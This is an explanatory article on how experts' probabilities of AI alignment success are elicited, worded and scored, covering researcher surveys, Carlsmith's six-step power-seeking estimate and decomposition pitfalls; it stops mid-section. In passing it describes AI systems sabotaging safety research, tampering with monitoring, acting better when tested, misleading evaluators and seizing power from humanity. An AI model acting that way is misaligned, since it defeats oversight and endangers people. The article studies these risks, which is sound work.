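# Eliciting and scoring experts' probabilities that AI alignment will succeed

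## What a probability of alignment success is, and how one can be judged

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend. A probability of alignment success is one person's estimate of the chance that developers will manage this for advanced systems. Success means that the systems do what their developers intend in some studies, and what humanity intends in others. Researchers, companies and governments cite these estimates when they argue about how fast to build AI and under what rules.

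Experts also cite p(doom), a person's informal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term went mainstream in September 2026, after a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly gave a figure above 10%. The probability of alignment success and p(doom) need not add up to 100%, because an aligned system could serve someone bent on mass murder and, as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a misaligned one may never do harm.

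### The alignment problem in brief

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The measure is a proxy for what they actually want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and this proxy. The gap is nearly zero in some fields that have a reliable checker, though most human wishes have none. For example, a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a system that satisfies it has done what its developers wanted.

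*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways in which training goes wrong. In goal misspecification, the proxy used in training is faulty. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers could not have detected this problem from the agent's training scores, because fetching the coin and going to that spot had always earned the same reward.

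Making a system more intelligent would not obviously solve this problem. The system might recognise what its designers really want and still pursue the objective they gave it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this possibility to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.

Success is also hard to define. A system could follow a user's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. Großmann argues that there is no single, stable target among them, and that bad outcomes alone cannot show that a system was misaligned. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That would have been aligned behaviour by the knowledge and intentions of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone judging only by consequences would have to call the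 same act misaligned. Anyone checking a forecast about alignment therefore has to specify the target beforehand. Großmann also holds that nobody can guarantee alignment outside narrow, well-specified tasks. A forecaster who accepts that would give "alignment solved once and for all" a probability near zero, but might still expect most systems to behave well.

### Why people ask experts

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed. Statisticians call such a group of past cases a reference class. Advanced AI has no obvious reference class, because there are no records of how other civilisations fared after building such systems.

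Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain that a forecaster can argue from past cases, deduce the answer from a trusted model, or rely on judgement. Forecasts of asteroid strikes combine the first two. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use a physical relation between the energy of an impact and its frequency to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for human extinction through AI, and their reasoning also applies to alignment success. A theory linking good scores in training to good conduct afterwards would help, but *Alignment via Generalization* starts by admitting that the field lacks one.

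Some analysts have tried reference classes anyway. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combined several and arrived at starting probabilities for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff thinks the exercise supports concern about AI without relying on speculation, but notes that most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing about losing control of a superintelligent machine from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Even if the classes are informative, the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, and deciding which classes deserve weight again requires judgement.

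People who have thought about AI alignment give very different answers when asked how likely it is to succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the numbers mean and whether anyone can test the judgement behind them.

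### What a personal probability means

One reason to ask for a number is that words are too vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observe in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context.

A probability of alignment success expresses a degree of belief. The standard way to make that precise is with a bet, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if alignment succeeds and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 25 cents, your probability of success is 25%. Real bets distort the answer, most of all when the event would make the winnings worthless. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid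 him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what price you consider fair, whether or not you trade.

Betting prices also show why a person's probabilities have to fit together. Suppose someone gives success 25% and failure 60%, with no third possibility. They should then be willing to sell both tickets for a total of 85 cents. One of the tickets must pay out a dollar, so they lose 15 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose probabilities obey the ordinary rules is safe from it. But consistency is a weak requirement, since someone who gives success 25% and failure 75% meets it, and so does someone who gives them 99% and 1%.

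A single outcome can only partly decide between those two people. Suppose a forecaster says 25% and alignment succeeds. This does not prove the forecaster wrong, because events with a 25% chance happen about one time in four, nor would failure have proved the forecaster right. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Success would still be some evidence in favour of a rival who had said 90%, by a ratio of 90 to 25, but luck could easily explain such a modest advantage.

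Some theorists rejected one-off probabilities as meaningless, including Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in an endless series of trials. He held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey instead judged an opinion by the habit that produces it. If someone habitually concludes from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, the best degree of confidence for that habit is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By the same reasoning, anyone judging a forecaster should compare many of the forecaster's predictions with what happened.

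### Calibration and discrimination

Such a collection can show a forecaster's calibration and discrimination, which are separate qualities. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 20% of the events given a probability of 20% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The invented record below covers ten events, four of which happened.

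| Events | Happened? | Ana's forecast for each | Ben's forecast for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 40% | 95% |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 5% |
| 5 | No | 40% | 95% |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | No | 40% | 5% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because she said 40% every time and 40% of the events happened. But her forecasts are useless to anyone who needs to know which events to prepare for. Ben sorted eight of the ten events correctly but was overconfident. Three of the four events he rated at 95% happened, as did one of the six he rated at 5%. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, depends on both calibration and the ability to tell events apart. Ben's score here is 0.18 and Ana's is 0.24, where lower is better. Ten events would be far too few to judge a real person's calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster could have Ben's record through bad luck.

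The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose original paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), includes a real case much like Ben's. The paper tabulates 85 forecasts of rain. It rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and after 7% of those below 20%. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier advised them to adjust their scale. That would not help Ana, because replacing her 40% with another number would not separate one event from another.

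### Whose probabilities people compare

Studies of AI risk compare the answers of several overlapping groups. Safety researchers work on reducing the risks of advanced AI through technical research, strategy or policy. Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, and most do not work on catastrophic risk. Domain experts are people selected for a study because they know the subject, and they can come from either group of researchers. Superforecasters are selected for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, and may know little about AI.

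The case for including them begins with a much-quoted study of expert predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. The specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues later cautioned that the study did little to draw out the experts' best work, because it promised them anonymity and held no open competition.

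In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, invited five university-based groups to compete to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, began its first year with 2,246 volunteers who had at least a bachelor's degree. The first superforecasters were the project's 60 most accurate forecasters from that year, roughly the top 2%, whom it put in five teams of twelve (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

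They did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had made them look good. On forecasts from the first week of a question, their mean Brier score was 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone, on the version of the scale that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). This is good evidence that some forecasting skill lasts, but it does not show how much of their advantage came from picking the right people, since they also worked in elite teams and knew about their flattering label. The organisers chose the 2% cutoff, and it does not mark a natural boundary.

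Over two years, the Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the organisers picked events that they judged to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody had tested whether the same methods help with rare, extreme events, and they see statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fade as events become rarer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the announcement would give us no reason to expect aliens. Comparing domain experts with superforecasters on alignment therefore means weighing knowledge of the subject against proven accuracy on other subjects, and the tournament results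 do not show which should count for more.

### How the methods developed

Brier worked in a field where forecasters learned the outcome within hours. He worried that they would report whatever earned a good score instead of their real opinions, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Other people needed probabilities for things they could not observe at all. In the 1950s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the military, developed the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an account of it in 1963.

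Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty, since nobody can wait for a reactor design to fail often enough to count the failures. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk assessment of five nuclear plants (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). This kind of work is called expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting probabilities from knowledgeable people when data alone cannot supply them.

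The first polls on AI risk were much simpler. Between 2012 and 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put questions to 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, those in philosophy and other speculative fields gave an existential catastrophe a chance of around 20%, and technical researchers gave it around 7%. Katja Grace and colleagues approached 1,634 researchers in 2016 and 2017. People who thought the subject silly may not have replied to either poll. A later survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett went only to people working on AI safety and governance. Even their answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%.

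Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts is to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast concerns the death of everyone. Judging a probability of alignment success before relying on it therefore involves examining five things. The first is the wording of the question, which determines what event the probability refers to. The second is how the organisers elicited and combined the answers. The third is how the forecasts are scored, including the substitutes used when the outcome won't be known in time. The fourth is how earlier predictions by the same kinds of people compare with what happened. The fifth is the forecaster's job, field and community, which may have influenced the estimate before anyone asked for it.

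## How the question is worded, and the answers each wording has drawn

"Will AI alignment succeed?" can refer to at least five events. Researchers might find a method that reliably gives an AI system the goals its designers choose. Developers might use such a method, and use it well enough that their systems do what they intend. Humanity might avoid extinction. People might avoid permanently losing control of their future. Or the long-term future might turn out to be good.

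Any of these can happen without the next. A company racing its competitors could fail to use a sound method. Humans could survive but have no say in what happens to them, or they could keep full control and use it badly.

Public statements about AI risk differ in which of these events they describe. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spoke of at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026) reported that remark under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, although people could permanently lose control and survive. Christiano also described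 what he expects if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That forecast does not include the probability that alignment will become more robust.

### Why success is not one minus p(doom)

Alignment fails when an AI system does not do what its developers intended, but that failure does not always lead to catastrophe. For example, a company might discover that its most capable system has been quietly sabotaging safety research. Its engineers might then cut the system's network access, restrict it to work they can check, and later retire it before it causes a catastrophe.

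Suppose a system follows its owner's instructions perfectly, and the owner seizes power permanently by using it to run an army and a police force that never refuse an order. If success means that the system does what its developers or owners intend, alignment succeeded, but many people would still count the result as doom.

People who work on these risks take the danger of a human seizure of power seriously. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey and agreed to have their answers published. Forty-three of them wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. They may have thought that fewer people were working on preventing a human takeover, so their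 answers don't show that they considered one more likely.

To get from a probability of success to p(doom), a forecaster has to add up two routes to catastrophe:

p(doom) = P(success) × P(catastrophe if alignment succeeds) + P(failure) × P(catastrophe if alignment fails)

Two invented forecasters show how much the subtraction can hide.

| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | 60% | 90% |
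| Catastrophe if it succeeds | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if it fails | 30% | 60% |
| p(doom) | 15% | 15% |

Subtracting p(doom) from 100% would give Carla and Dev each an 85% probability of alignment success, which neither holds. Twelve of Carla's 15 percentage points of p(doom) come from failed alignment, while nine of Dev's 15 come from scenarios where alignment succeeds. The formula assumes that someone builds advanced AI, so a forecaster who doubts this needs a third term for the possibility that nobody does.

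### What AI researchers have answered

The most widely cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey. In October 2023, the group emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, reaching about 18,500 working addresses, and offered $50 for taking part. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation described the topic vaguely to avoid attracting mainly people already worried about AI.

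The researchers had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among its possible long-run effects, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first concerned "future AI advances" causing this, the second concerned "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

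| Event in the 2023 survey | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

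The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines nonetheless reduced the result to a single 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

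The wording about control comes closest to a question about failed alignment. Researchers who received it gave a higher mean than those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause those outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The smaller 2022 survey found a similar gap, with means of 20.5% for the control wording and 15.7% for the general one. Perhaps respondents gave higher probabilities because a stated cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

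The jump in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 51.4% of those asked about control gave 10% or more, just enough to move the median to 10%. The share was lower for the other two wordings, but at least 41% for both.

The mean probability for an extremely bad outcome was only 9%, though such an outcome should be at least as likely as extinction, which is the example given for it. The format may explain the low figure. Respondents who must divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes can raise one probability only by lowering another, while those who see only the question about extinction have no such constraint. The trend also depends on the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7% to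 16.2%.

Grace and colleagues also described the alignment problem to some respondents, using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system will carry out a request literally, even when people wanted something else. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Neither figure is a probability of success, because researchers can think a problem unusually hard and still expect someone to solve it in time.

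The median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, and none of the medians in 2022 or 2023 was lower. AI Impacts does not appear to have published its 2024 results. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon. In November 2026, Kauk (2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the question about AI advances to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models are hardly an independent panel of experts, since they learned from text that people wrote.

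Other surveys of AI researchers have measured opinions that are easy to mistake for probabilities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". This appears to be the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4%. The finding need not contradict AI Impacts' result, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something else. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

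*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy and doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance may find that intolerable and support a pause, while someone who gives it 20% may oppose one for fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

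### What people working on AI risk have answered

People who work on AI risk have generally given higher numbers, though they were answering different questions. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Forty-four (about 38%) replied.

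Bensinger asked for the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of each of two causes. When the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. When it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to nearly 99%.

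The question about research came with a thought experiment to show what "enough" might mean. Respondents could picture ten thousand well-organised top researchers working on technical safety for the equivalent of 200 years, well before anyone built human-level AI. They gave the probability that our future would be drastically worse than the future of a world that made such an effort.

Some respondents gave very different answers to the two questions. One gave 20% for too little research and 90% for systems not doing what people intended, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, saw three ways research might not help: whoever built the system might apply the solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always lose out to more capable ones, or alignment might be impossible. For these people, the probability that researchers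 do enough technical work is a poor guide to the probability that AI systems will do what people want.

Others were unsure what they were estimating. One pointed out that "drastically less" could describe a ruined world or a wonderful one that might have been better still, and gave a number between the two readings. Another gave 50% for systems not doing what people intended, then noticed that this included futures in which nobody ever built advanced AI, and put the figure at about 15% without them. A third observed that the people deploying AI might have bad intentions, so the future could be better if systems disobeyed them. That respondent had given 56% but would have said 38% if taking the words literally.

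Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed people at many of the same organisations, and 75 answered. Their question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Such catastrophes include those caused by deliberate misuse, so one should be more likely than a catastrophe through misalignment alone. But the mean answer was 23%, compared with about 40% for Bensinger's question about intentions.

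One possible reason is the answer format. Bensinger left a blank for a number. Carlier and colleagues offered a list that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that such a list leads respondents to think low answers are normal. The mix of respondents' employers also differed between the surveys, and its effect can't be separated from the list's.

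The organisers of the February 2026 summit asked one question about risk: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%. The organisers had invited people already concerned about such risks.

Their question does not mention AI. One respondent thought complete extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and was thinking of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question left the cause open, so the 25% is not specifically a forecast about misaligned AI.

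The respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. In 2090, AI systems might run the world with no human able to overrule them, but act on values that most people would endorse after careful thought. One respondent would not count this as disempowerment, because human preferences would still have a major influence. Another did not assume that disempowerment makes the future bad, and so might well count it. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even today. People who expect the same future could therefore give different answers, so part of the spread from 5% to 95% may come from disagreement about the word's meaning.

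### How much wording alone can change an answer

To test how much the wording matters, researchers can give two wordings to randomly chosen halves of the same group, as AI Impacts did with its questions about when AI would reach various milestones. Comparing one survey with another cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the respondents differ too.

Half of the respondents received fixed years and estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves within each group. The average reached a 50% chance after 34 years for the group given fixed years and after 17 years for the group given fixed probabilities.

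The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. If experts use one format to estimate when alignment might succeed and the other to estimate when dangerous AI might arrive, the formats alone could produce a gap of many years between the two dates.

An even larger difference appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. This gap was 69 years, and it had exceeded 60 years in both earlier surveys, even though occupations seem to consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

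The choice of noun may not explain all of this. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have imagined employers replacing workers, although they were told to consider only whether automation was feasible.

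The most extreme result comes from members of the public. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in different ways. Some saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question.

Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the answer format together, so the result does not show which change mattered. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has replicated an effect of this size. Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. If familiarity with unlikely events corrected the error, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should also have given much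 lower probabilities than those who had not, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. These are reasonable arguments that researchers meant what they wrote, but they do not show that 5% is accurate.

Some changes in wording make no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about reducing bias in AI models, before asking how much society should prioritise the field. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of respondents who had not seen it. So researchers have to test a wording to find out whether it matters. For a probability of alignment success, they would need to ask comparable groups about the same event in several ways and publish each result, instead of only a combined figure.

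### Writing a question that someone can settle

Even if everyone understands a question in the same way, nobody can score the answers until someone decides what happened. Forecasters call this resolving the question. A question that can be resolved needs five things:

1. an event that somebody could observe, involving specified AI systems
2. a threshold for how much of it is enough
3. a date by which it must happen
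4. a judge, with access to the necessary evidence
5. rules for unclear cases, including missing evidence and disagreement between judges

The summit's question is about a permanent loss of human power by 2100, but nobody could know in that year whether the loss was permanent. A workable question might be whether humans had been unable to overrule AI systems for the previous ten years, though that is a different event.

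In 2023, AI Impacts asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. It defined true reasons as a correct explanation of the system's internal decision-making that people can understand. Of the 912 respondents, 20% thought this more likely than not. The question does not specify who would judge the outcome or how many of a system's choices users must be able to understand.

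Now take a vague question about alignment success: "Will developers have solved AI alignment by 2030?" One way to rewrite it, with invented details, is this:

> Five auditors, named before forecasting begins, will identify the AI agent with the most weekly users on 1 January 2030. They will draw 100,000 tasks at random from its real use during 2030 and compare its conduct with the rules its developer had published by 1 January. The answer is yes if at least four auditors agree, by 31 March 2031, that the agent broke the rules in no more than 10 of the 100,000 tasks and tampered with monitoring in none of the 100,000. A breach counts even if a user tricked the agent into it. If the auditors cannot get the records, or fewer than four agree on an answer, the question is void.

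The developer's published rules stand in for its intentions. Fixing these rules in advance also deals with Großmann's objection that people could otherwise judge a system by consequences nobody foresaw. The auditors use records of real tasks because an agent might behave better when it recognises a test. The separate monitoring condition prevents thousands of harmless tasks from making up for one dangerous act.

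The threshold applies to the sample, so forecasters still have to allow for luck. An agent that breaks the rules in exactly one task in 10,000 would produce ten breaches in the sample on average. It would stay within the limit only about 58% of the time, even if it never tampered with monitoring.

The rule about missing records voids the question when a developer refuses access, because counting a refusal as a no would fail a well-behaved agent with a secretive developer. But the developers with the worst results may be the most likely to refuse, in which case the questions that do reach a verdict would make AI agents look better than they are.

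The rewritten question is much narrower than the original. It covers only how well one popular agent follows published rules in everyday work, and leaves out a more capable system that a company keeps for internal use, or an owner who uses an obedient system to seize power. A forecaster could reasonably answer 90% to this question and still give only a 30% chance that systems far more capable than people will be aligned.

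## Breaking the question into steps and conditions

A forecaster who gives alignment a 30% chance of success may be unable to say where the 30% came from. Decomposition makes the reasoning visible. The forecaster lists the things that must all happen for an outcome to occur, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. Each probability has to assume that everything earlier on the list has already happened:

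P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of building a dangerous system, a 40% chance of releasing it if it builds one, and a 10% chance of losing control of it after release. The chance of all three is 2%. The 10% has to be an estimate for a company that would build and release a dangerous system, and such a company may be less careful than most.

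### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe. By this he meant, roughly, an event such as extinction that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded research on AI risk.

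The systems he had in mind beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. They appear in the table as "advanced agents."

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
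| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some released agents seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Agents permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

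Carlsmith gave a reason for each number. He based the 65% for affordable agents on his own forecast of AI progress. He put the probability of incentives to build them at 80% because planning and an understanding of power would help with many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might do the same work.

His 40% for the difficulty of alignment reflects two opposing considerations. He expected it to be very hard to build an agent that would behave well in every possible situation. But an agent only has to behave well in the situations it meets, where people can monitor it and limit what it can do. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before release, unless the agent hid them.

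He thought a trillion dollars of damage was fairly likely once the earlier steps had happened, because some developers would take risks and pressure others to follow. But that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought people might regain control before losing everything. He admitted he had not thought much about the last step.

His 5% estimate leaves a 95% chance of no catastrophe, but 35 of those 95 percentage points cover worlds where nobody can affordably build advanced agents by 2070. Alignment isn't tested in those worlds, so the 95% is not a probability of alignment success. If we assume that developers can build such agents, the chance of catastrophe rises to 7.9%. If we also assume strong incentives to do so, the chance of power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage is 26%, and most people would call that a serious failure of alignment even if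 humanity recovered.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He left the original six numbers in the report.

### The same steps with other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own estimates, ranging from 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) to more than 77%. The median was just under 3%. Two reviewers arrived at about 2% for nearly opposite reasons, and the table shows their answers as A and B.

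Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, also asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the steps. They answered alone at first, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith compared their median answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

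| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable agents | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | No answer | 70% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

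Reviewer A doubted that advanced agents would arrive by 2070 but expected enormous damage if developers released misaligned ones. Reviewer B expected the agents to arrive and alignment to be hard, but thought people would prevent the damage. If both became certain that developers could build such agents, A's estimate would rise to about 17% and B's to only 2.5%. Readers could not have seen this difference from the overall estimates alone.

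The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment itself. Multiplying their first three medians gives 42%, twice his 21%. Their overall estimate was lower than his because they expected people to contain the failures, and because they put the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at only 40%. Carlsmith regards that last step as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. He said the exercise had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but the written arguments had not changed his mind much.

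Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for all six steps gives 0.2%, not the 1% they gave for the whole argument. This doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent. The median at each step may come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not match anyone's overall opinion.

### How small changes multiply

If Carlsmith's estimates had been ten percentage points too low at every step, the product would be 75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 100%, or 12.7%, with the last step capped at 100%. If they had been ten points too high, it would be 1.6%. Many people would struggle to say whether their confidence in such a claim was 40% or 50%, yet errors of this size can change the result almost eightfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates himself, he got a range of about 1% to 40%.

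An error of a given size changes the product of the steps' probabilities most when it falls on the step with the lowest probability. Raising a step from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

Splitting a step in two can lower the final estimate even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Carlsmith's step about disempowerment could be split into the claims that agents keep gaining power despite efforts to stop them, and that they then take it permanently from nearly everyone. Giving each claim a probability of about 63% would preserve his 40% for the whole step. But a forecaster who is unsure about both may write 50% twice, which gives the pair a probability of 25% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5.1% to 3.2%.

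### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics call this tendency the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's reasoning implied at most a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, or 25% overall, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

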